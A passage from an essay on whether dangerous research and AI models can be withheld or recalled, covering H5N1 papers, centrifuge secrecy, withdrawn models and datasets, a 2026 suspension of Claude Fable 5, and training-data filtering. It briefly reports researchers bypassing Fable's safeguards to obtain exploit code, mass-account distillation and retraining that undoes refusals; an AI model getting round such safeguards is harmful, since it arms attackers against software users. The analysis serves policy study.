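The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and further data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and supported publishing Fouchier's data and methods by 12 votes to 6, subject to some scientific clarifications. The majority now thought that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near future, that the results could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could immediately be used for harm and doubted that the health benefits would come soon. Most members had changed their minds about the danger, so the reversal isn't simply a case of secrecy proving impossible.

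The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reports that the American government accepted the new advice on 20 April. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The Dutch government had meanwhile used a stronger tool, an export licence requirement. Van der Bruggen recalls in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) that it was the only instrument the government could find, and that Fouchier applied for the licence under protest. If he had published without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in April 2012. Erasmus argued in court that scientists should not need one, and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that judgment because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case to bring. This left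 it unclear whether a government could require a licence for a scientific paper.

The dispute had more effect on the experiments than on the papers. In January 2012 flu researchers, about 40 according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, agreed to suspend this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes in government laboratories, the White House suspended new funding for such experiments on flu and two other viruses. These measures applied to laboratories that the authorities could identify and, in many cases, funded. They did not require anyone to take back information. The board concluded that reviewers should look for such dangers early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready to publish.

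### Why the restrictions did not hold

A legal order binds only people under the issuer's authority, so one publisher outside its reach is enough to defeat it. Warren's injunction was against Morland, his editors and their magazine, but the newspaper in Madison was not a party to the case. Fouchier and Kawaoka worked on different continents, so a Dutch licence requirement could not have stopped the American paper, and no American law gave the advisory board power over either paper.

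Secret information can be reconstructed without a leak. Warren's own example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few people could have done that, so a restriction may still work against everyone else. But once one person publishes a reconstruction, others can use it without being able to do the work themselves.

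Suppression also attracts attention, which Bostrom counts as a separate hazard. Few people would have heard of a voice scrambler from Seattle if the Patent Office had let the application through. It's hard to say how much this matters, because nobody can count the readers an uncensored article would have had. Failures are also overrepresented in the record, because well-publicized ones leave court files and newspaper stories, while successful suppression may leave no trace.

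One attempt succeeded fairly quietly in 1950. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American weapons programme, objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine stopped the presses, changed the text, and recalled and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. This was possible because the publisher cooperated and could still get the copies back. The Los Alamos library could likewise remove its two reports from the shelves because they were in one place and few people knew about them. The reports may really have been secret until the lawsuit gave people a reason to look for them, but even the judge could not tell whether they were.

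### The gas centrifuge

The best example of partial success is a whole line of research, on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. In the late 1950s the West Germans and the Dutch were developing centrifuges openly, to make fuel for power stations. American officials became alarmed in 1960, when the contractor Union Carbide reported that even a country with little industry could use centrifuges to make material for a bomb within about eight years. A small plant would use little electricity and be easy to hide.

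The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) shows that the commission's staff understood that American secrecy would be useless if the Germans continued to publish, and that classification could cover only the latest advances because earlier results were already public. British experts later pointed out that someone could build inefficient but adequate centrifuges from the published results. The commission's chairman, John McCone, doubted that anyone could keep the technology under control but thought it "worth trying".

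*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes negotiations over classifying centrifuge research that took up most of 1960. The Germans worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme and insisted on confidential talks. A trade journal then obtained the details, and in October *The New York Times* ran a front-page story, so the effort to hide centrifuges made them better known worldwide. Even so, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and the United States all agreed to classify their work by early 1961. In late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for the older method of enrichment and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information.

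For about 15 years, only a handful of countries used centrifuges industrially. The papers of the 1950s were still known, but the four governments had stopped the public version of the technology from improving while they improved their own machines. They could do this because they controlled most of the advanced research outside the Soviet Union, and because building a centrifuge takes years of engineering that the early papers did not cover.

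It is unclear how much of the delay was due to secrecy, since few countries may have tried to build centrifuges in those years. Union Carbide estimated in 1964 that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a plant on its own, or five if it knew something of American developments. For a less industrial country, the figures were about nine and seven. By that estimate, secrecy gained two or three years for the governments that kept it. The delay could be much shorter for anyone who had the right expert. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had helped to develop a simple, reliable centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and rebuilt it in Virginia after his release. Starting from that design, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people had a group of linked centrifuges working within 15 months.

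In the mid-1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole blueprints from the Dutch plant, and his organisation later supplied the technology to Iran and North Korea. But to build a plant, Khan and his associates also had to buy equipment through secret networks of suppliers, and governments could still try to block those purchases after the theft.

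## Can released AI weights, code and datasets be recalled?

Khan still had to buy centrifuge equipment, but someone who has a model's weights needs only computers to run it, so a government would have to get the copies back to reverse a release. Several companies and universities have tried to withdraw models and datasets after releasing them.

### Three models

In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA. Meta offered the weights only to researchers, officials and members of civil society, and approved applicants case by case. In early March, somebody posted the files as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so no single company stores them.

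Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its way of sharing models. Meta also appeared to be sending takedown requests, including one to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in which it accused a user who had uploaded the model of copyright infringement. The user's page went offline, but the torrents stayed up, and CyberScoop found that somebody had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page. The takedown may have made the model less convenient for a few people to download, but Meta could no longer choose who used it.

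In April 2024 a group of Microsoft researchers, posting as WizardLM, announced a family of three language models called WizardLM-2 in *Introducing WizardLM-2*. They had uploaded the weights of two models and promised the third within days. Microsoft deleted the weights a few hours later because the researchers had forgotten a compulsory test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere.

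OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, had launched its own copy just before the withdrawal and kept offering it. Another company, Novita AI, was still selling access to the larger model in October 2025. Microsoft could not easily have complained of copyright infringement, as Meta had, because Microsoft had released both models under an irrevocable licence that lets anyone copy them. Microsoft could still hold back the third model, which nobody outside the company had received.

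Runway withdrew the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 about two years after publishing it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the model's training data included links to images of child sexual abuse, and that the model was the most popular one for generating explicit images. David Thiel, who wrote the report, said that legitimate platforms could stop offering the model for download (Fortune, 2023).

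Eight months later the model was still on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it in August 2024, days after the researcher David Evan Harris asked the company why it was still there. Runway called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, so it is unclear how much the criticism contributed.

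In the month before Stable Diffusion v1-5 was removed from Hugging Face, people and programs downloaded it more than six million times. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) found it still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of modified versions. Two years later, Hugging Face hosted a copy uploaded by a user called flishh, whose *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes it as a mirror of Runway's deleted page. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until someone updated the address.

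In all three cases, the publisher could delete its own copy and sometimes persuade a website to delete another, but nobody who had already downloaded the model lost it. These were weak attempts, though. Meta used copyright complaints, Microsoft was correcting a clerical mistake, and Runway did not publicly ask anyone else to stop hosting its model. Large commercial websites chose to keep the copies online, and a law could have forced them to remove the files. Such a law would not have reached private copies or torrents, but it might have deterred people who only try the first search result. Thiel's proposal also did not aim for total erasure, since it concerned only legitimate platforms.

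### Datasets and their descendants

Researchers have followed withdrawn datasets more systematically. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed 946 papers that cited three collections of pictures of people, or later datasets and models based on them. The creators of two collections, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after an investigation raised ethical concerns about how the pictures were gathered and used. MS-Celeb-1M was used to train face recognition, and DukeMTMC to test programs that follow people from one camera to the next.

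| What Peng and colleagues looked for | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets containing the original images | Five still available | Two still available |
| Models trained on the data | Still in 20 GitHub repositories | None found |
| Uses in papers published in 2020, in a one-fifth sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was typical, papers published in 2020 used the first dataset or its derivatives about 270 times and the second about 365 times. Some of those projects must have begun before the withdrawal, so not every use shows that a researcher ignored it. Peng and colleagues regard their figures as minimums because they had no systematic way to find every derivative and did not study use outside published research.

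People used DukeMTMC's data more than MS-Celeb-1M's, even though the original DukeMTMC had apparently vanished, because most of them didn't need the original. Somebody had cropped it into a smaller dataset for recognising the same person in different pictures, and this version had become much more popular. Making it took little work, since a program could do the cropping automatically. Peng and colleagues counted 41 derivatives of the three collections. Deleting an original doesn't remove these, and the people who made them may never hear that it has gone.

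The withdrawals were also badly explained. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and left only filler text on the website. One of the creators of DukeMTMC apologised unofficially for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects. A researcher who noticed that the data had gone could easily have thought it was fine to use another copy. A clear warning, together with conferences refusing papers that used the data, might have done more to stop people using it. It probably wouldn't have stopped everyone, because scientists also keep citing retracted papers.

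Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined later. Peng and colleagues had found 21 GitHub projects that offered models trained on the dataset, whereas *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects still using it in December 2022. The second search was a rough one, done by typing the dataset's name into Google, so part of the drop may reflect the different method. Newer datasets could also have replaced MS-Celeb-1M for ordinary technical reasons.

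Some critics of AI datasets don't want them withdrawn. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) found pornography and degrading stereotypes in LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, but opposed retraction because researchers have trouble getting such data to study. It recommended a stricter licence instead. The example of MS-Celeb-1M is discouraging, because its licence allowed only non-commercial research but just 3 of the 21 projects repeated that restriction. The objection to retraction is still sound, since critics who respect a withdrawal lose the data while less scrupulous users keep their copies.

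The same nonprofit, LAION, later released the much larger LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data. According to 404 Media, LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023, as soon as Stanford reported that it contained more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, about a third of which outside experts had confirmed. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse material removed.

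LAION-5B consists of captions and links to images on other people's websites. This makes a partial recall possible, because when a website deletes an image, the link to it stops working in every copy of the dataset. The deletion doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded the image or trained a model on it. Stanford asked everyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, but couldn't force them to.

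Code is even easier to keep in circulation than data, because the files are small and a competent programmer can often rewrite what is missing. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study of how AI researchers share their work, gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Microsoft worried about offensive replies, so it published the model without the code needed to get any text out of it. Substitutes for that code were already online, and users who found one could use the model's full capabilities.

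### Why a hosted model can be stopped

DialoGPT illustrates a general difficulty that Shevlane describes, which is that an AI model rarely has a separate part responsible for its harmful uses. A censor can often black out the dangerous paragraph of a report and publish the rest, but the same model weights can generate both an advertisement and a fraudulent email. Shevlane therefore recommends treating a model as a tool that people may use under conditions, rather than as information to hand over.

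When someone uses a hosted model, their computer sends each request to the developer's computers. A program there checks the user's account and may screen the request for signs of misuse. The model then produces an answer, which another program may screen before the user sees it. The weights stay on the developer's computers. Because every request goes through these steps, the developer can close an account, add a screening program, replace the weights or switch the model off, and the change takes effect from the next request.

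Once people have downloaded a model, they can run it on their own computers without the developer's involvement or an internet connection. The developer can publish a better version but can't install it on other people's machines, and it doesn't know who has received copies from whom.

Shevlane mentions one case in which a company took back information its customers had downloaded. Amazon deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from people's Kindle e-readers after learning that it had no right to sell them. It could do this because it controlled the Kindle's software. A customer who had moved a book to another device would have kept it. The developer of an open model usually doesn't control the software that runs the model.

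Some results turn out to be important only later. Shevlane connects this problem with the Collingridge dilemma, named after the author of a 1980 book on controlling technology. People tend to learn what a technology does to society only after it has become too widespread to withdraw. Hosting a model helps with both parts of the dilemma, because the developer can observe some of what people do with it and can still withdraw access.

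One of Shevlane's examples is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted model from 2020. A company used it to run a text adventure game, AI Dungeon, and in April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players were generating sexual stories about children. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this use had somewhat surprised them. OpenAI asked the company to add a filter. The filter was clumsy, and players complained that it flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", but the company could add it to an existing product and correct it later. If OpenAI had released the weights, it might never have learned of this use, and could not have added a filter to anyone's copy.

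But monitoring has limits. In 2020 Liam Porr, a student without access to GPT-3, sent requests to the model through a doctoral student who had access. For two weeks he posted self-help articles that the model had mostly written, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a popular forum. The text itself was unobjectionable, and OpenAI could not see that Porr was presenting it as human writing. He stopped on his own once he had made his point.

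Hosting a model doesn't prevent distillation either, though OpenAI tried to make it harder by limiting how much each customer could use GPT-3 and by showing only the five most likely continuations of a text. A company that can stop a model may also be slow to do so, because withdrawing a permitted use upsets the customers who pay for it.

### Nineteen days in June

The most drastic recall of a hosted model so far took place in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a few trusted partners, who used it to protect software against attack.

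The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

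According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the problem look minor, and the government's letter did not give its reasons. But if the test is right, the order removed an ability that anyone could still get from other models.

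While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the new classifier in place for every user. Mythos went back only to American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic has since also adjusted Fable's biology safeguards, and sends requests that could help with both medicine and weapons to a different model.

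LLaMA could not have been recalled this way. A few hours after the order, hundreds of millions of people had lost access to Fable, and nobody had to find or delete any copies. Anthropic could also fix the model and restore access, so this kind of recall suits cases where the evidence of danger is weak. But users kept the answers and programs they had obtained in the first three days, and the people defending software lost Mythos along with everyone else.

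It also depended on the weights staying secret. If someone had stolen the file during those three days, the thief would still have had a working model after the order stopped law-abiding users.

### Removing the danger before release

A developer who wants to publish weights has to deal with foreseeable misuse beforehand. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because anyone who has the weights can undo that training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge from entering the weights at all.

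The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the training text. They wanted to exclude biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. To measure this knowledge safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts and laboratory techniques.

The filter had two stages. A language model first extracted a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms and passed more than 90 per cent of the documents without further checks. The rest went to a small AI model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. In the strictest version, they skipped this second check and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8 per cent of those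 in the main stage of training. The two-stage filter needed less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training, so compute is not much of an obstacle.

The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the unwanted biology and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on the missing subject. The models withstood up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. They had to learn the subject almost from the beginning, whereas a model trained not to discuss a subject still has the knowledge in its weights.

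Filtering affects only what is in the weights. When someone supplied the missing information with the question, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Another type of safeguard helped against this, but no defence in the study withstood attackers who both retrained the model and gave it documents. The biology papers are still in libraries and online, so filtering removes a source of knowledgeable help but doesn't make any of the facts secret.

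The experiment also doesn't show how well filtering would work against an attacker with more resources or in a stronger model. The models had been trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. They were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and guessing would have got a quarter right. A leading model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it had learned.

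General progress can also outweigh the effect of filtering training data. In a hypothetical case, an old model scores 30 per cent on a hacking test. Its successor would have scored 90 per cent, but scores 80 because the developer removed texts about cyberattacks from its training data.

The new model still scores 50 points higher than the old one, instead of 60, so the developer has given up only a sixth of the improvement, even though the failure rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Someone who had been using the old model for attacks would get a far better one.

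Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it relies on general skill. If a model can find mistakes in a large program, a programmer can use it to fix them and an intruder can use it to exploit them. A developer can leave out texts about attacks, but not programming itself, which is one of the main things people want such models for. A single test score also can't show which abilities a filter has removed. The same drop in score would matter much more if the model had lost the abilities needed for the most destructive attacks than if it had lost the ability to do textbook exercises.

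Filtering has the same weakness as reviewing papers before publication, because a developer can only filter out dangers it has thought of. A company that overlooks a dangerous topic in a hosted model can add a classifier or train a replacement, but once it has published the weights, it can make those fixes only for its next model.

### How a released model ages

Downloaded weights stay the same while newer models overtake them. ZXC172, who re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 to preserve it, describes the model in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* as several major generations behind. Whether this makes an old model less harmful depends on what the harm requires.

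The ageing of a released model helps most where an attacker has to outdo a defender. If a published model can find a certain kind of flaw in software, the software's makers can later use a better model to find and fix the same flaws. The old model then finds little in systems that have installed the update. Giving Mythos to defenders while the public got a restricted version was an attempt to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. The benefit is smaller for systems that nobody updates, which are common among old industrial and medical equipment.

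Ageing does little to make a released model less dangerous if it is already good enough for the harmful purpose. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had several successors by August 2024 and was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. For people who wanted abusive images, its age was even an advantage, because the companies behind later versions had filtered the training data and added safeguards. Newer models also wouldn't reduce the danger from a model that could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, because the virus would stay the same. That danger would fall only if something else improved, such as vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

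An old model can also become more capable after its release. Anyone with a copy can train it further, connect it to a search engine, or give it documents that didn't exist when its developer tested it.

Recalling a model also becomes less useful once newer open models appear, because people who want its capabilities can download one of those instead. Open models tend to match the best hosted ones after some months, so the extra harm from any one leaked or published model may last only until the next comparable release. Even then, the total danger falls only if defenders have used those months to prepare.

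## How long does a withheld AI result stay secret?

A developer that never releases a result has nothing to recall, but the result stays secret only until someone else finds it independently, hears about it, copies it or steals it. AI companies have withheld enough results since 2019 to give a rough idea of how long that takes.

### GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue an opening sentence for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a paper about the model and the weights of a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training text and the training code. It released bigger versions in May and August and watched for misuse in between, which is known as staged release.

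Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, put their own full-sized copy online on 22 August, six months after the announcement. According to *OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-Created It Anyway* (Simonite, 2019), they used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. OpenAI's paper contained most of what they needed. It described the network and explained that the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, so they could gather a similar collection themselves. They adapted their training code from another group's public program.

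Gokaslan and Cohen argued that their release made little difference because many others could do the same. They were probably right that many others could, since OpenAI had written two days earlier that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But none of those groups had published a full-sized model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced that he would publish one, then decided against it after talking to OpenAI. OpenAI had persuaded more people than Szilard did in 1939, but in both cases one group that disagreed was enough to end the secrecy.

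OpenAI released the full model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people concluded that the alarm had been false, but the staged release did produce some useful information. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported a survey in which readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI could therefore see before releasing the full model that this last step was small, which it could not have known in February.

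The GPT-2 case is weaker evidence of how well a delay protects against a real danger, because the danger never appeared. It also doesn't show that six months is typical. In May 2020 OpenAI described a much larger model, GPT-3, in a detailed paper and again withheld the weights. Meta's deliberate imitation, OPT-175B, came out two years later, and even then only approved researchers could get the full-sized version. The method was public throughout those two years, but most groups lacked the money, chips and people to train such a large model.

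### From o1 to R1

OpenAI revealed far less about o1, a reasoning model it previewed on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and o1 was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. But it did not publish the method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

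Ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which performed about as well as o1, with the weights and a paper explaining how to train it. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a paper on a similarly trained model the same day. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of open and closed models on 17 tests, puts the interval between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months.

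The method was simpler than many outsiders had guessed. DeepSeek gave its model problems with answers that a program could check, had the model try each problem several times, and rewarded the attempts that beat the average of their group. The training strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the whole group. If one of four attempts is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training with rewards alone raised an early version's score on a competition mathematics test from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

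DeepSeek had already published this formula in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. It could still learn from o1 that much more reinforcement learning would improve results, which OpenAI's own charts showed. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' answers. Both statements could be true, since a company can work out a method itself and still save effort by copying some of the results.

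Secrecy accounts for only part of the 4.3 months. DeepSeek later reported that the main training runs for R1 took about 280 hours, or less than two weeks, on 512 chips. But those runs started from another DeepSeek model, V3, which was not finished until late 2024. Even if DeepSeek had known OpenAI's full recipe in September, it would still have needed V3, so withholding the recipe may have delayed R1 by a couple of months or hardly at all.

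The secret also seems to have lasted longer if we count from OpenAI's internal work. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, a forerunner of o1. R1 appeared 14 months after that report but only four months after o1 went on sale, which suggests that selling the model spurred competitors more than the rumours had.

### How far behind open models are

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match hosted ones. The table lists the cases above and two from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that compared models by their average score on four tests.

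| Model with withheld weights | Open model that caught up | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size (February 2019) | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy (August 2019) | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022), for approved researchers | 24 months |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 7 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |

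These delays depend on how one judges whether two models are equal. The French company Mistral said in December 2023 that its open model Mixtral matched GPT-3.5 on most tests. Accepting that as equality would shorten the third delay from 16 months to nine.

For more recent models, Epoch AI first estimated an average lag of three months on an index that combines many tests. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, and the average capability gap is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a lag of six to seven months for attacking computer systems. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open model at the beginning of December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

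Published test scores probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in its training text. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models are often more useful than open ones with similar scores, and expects companies with many paying customers to gain a further advantage by training on their feedback. Publishing a paper could not pass on that advantage, because it depends on having the customers.

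All these figures measure how soon the public gets an equally capable model, not how soon someone learns the secret. A developer may reach the same score by another route and never find out what its rival did. A government, or a competitor that offers its model only as a hosted service, may have caught up long before the first open model appeared. The count also starts when a product comes out, and its developer may already have had the underlying result for months.

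### How secrets spread

Independent discovery is the hardest channel to block. Suppose that k groups are looking for the same result, that each would need T months on average, and that each is equally likely to succeed in any month. The first success then comes, on average, after

T / k months.

If five groups are each expected to need 20 months to reproduce a withheld result, the first succeeds after four months on average, and the last after almost four years. If the first group publishes, the other four get the result at once, so the secret lasts only four months. If the first group also keeps quiet, some of the others may go without the result for years. Withholding a paper denies all of them a shortcut, so it works much better when the few leading groups all withhold. Several groups replicated GPT-2 without publishing before another published its replication.

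People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, several of them on GPT-3, and when they left in 2020 and 2021 they knew how to train large language models. California, where most of the big American AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Former employees must still keep specific trade secrets, but these are hard to distinguish from ordinary experience. Withholding a paper does not stop employees from taking what they know to a competitor. A company can limit the number of employees who know a method, but this also slows its own work.

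Withholding a paper removes the fullest hint about a result, but products and announcements give hints too, and a company can't sell or repair anything without giving some. The charts published with o1 are one example, and security patches are another. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, anyone who reads the patch can see where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published patches for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each time.

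Distillation requires access to the product but not a published paper. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Companies that host models try to hinder distillation by hiding raw reasoning and, as Analytics Insight reports, by limiting large-scale queries. Both measures make the models somewhat less useful to honest customers.

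Finally, a withheld result can be stolen. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files, many of them about the computers on which Google trains its models. He had allegedly started in May 2022, and Google did not find out until December 2023. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that in 2023 an intruder had read OpenAI employees' discussions of their technology. Withholding papers may even encourage theft, because people who want the results can no longer read them in a journal.

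So a decision not to publish mainly affects readers who would have learned the method from the paper, though it also slows independent discovery somewhat. A competitor that has hired the company's former employees, subscribes to its product or has a spy in its offices loses much less. Universities, small companies and amateurs lose most, because they have only the published record to go on. This is an advantage if the aim is to keep a method from criminals, most of whom also rely on the published record, but a serious weakness if the aim is to keep it from a well-funded rival.

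### Two companies, one theorem

In the autumn of 2026, AI models began solving many famous mathematical problems, and in several cases two companies solved the same one. These cases show how quickly a second discovery can follow the first.

The clearest example concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It consists of a long list of conditions, each about three yes-or-no variables, and the question is whether any set of answers satisfies all of them. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, the number of steps must grow exponentially for any method, at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

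An Anthropic research model found a method that refutes this on 16 October, as Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, recounts. It used 14 million tokens of output and no human input. On 26 October OpenAI announced its own refutation, in which the exponent n shrinks to roughly

n · log log n / √(log n)

Anthropic posted its paper the next day and described OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent. If Anthropic had decided on 16 October to withhold the method permanently, it would have stayed secret for ten days. Progress was even faster once the proofs were public. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on two theorists' blog, reports that two other researchers had written simpler versions by 28 October.

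Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle is far too big for any computer that could exist, so nobody had a safety reason to hide the result. The case is useful here for its dates.

In a similar case on 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture says that a certain formula for combining the numbers in a table can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar, though Anthropic's paper proves a higher minimum for the number of operations.

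The simplest explanation for such pairs is that both companies train similar models on much the same mathematical literature and set them the same well-known problems. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers from the University of California separately proved the same result, using the same OpenAI model in different ways. Two groups that consult the same model are not really independent. Two companies with different models are more independent, but they trained those models on mostly the same papers.

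A withheld result can also leak. In September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) covers the dispute, which also involves prompts that Buckmaster had typed into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says these could not have influenced its model. Whoever is right, researchers who use a hosted model to work on a secret result send parts of that result to the company that runs the model.

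A rumour that a rival has solved a problem can be a useful leak even if it contains no mathematics. A company that hears it knows where to direct its computing power, and that may be enough when a model can do the rest in hours. This makes the VP ≠ VNP case hard to interpret. OpenAI may already have had a finished, unpublished proof, or its researchers may have set their model to work harder when they heard that a proof was coming. The different minimums are evidence against copying but are consistent with either explanation.

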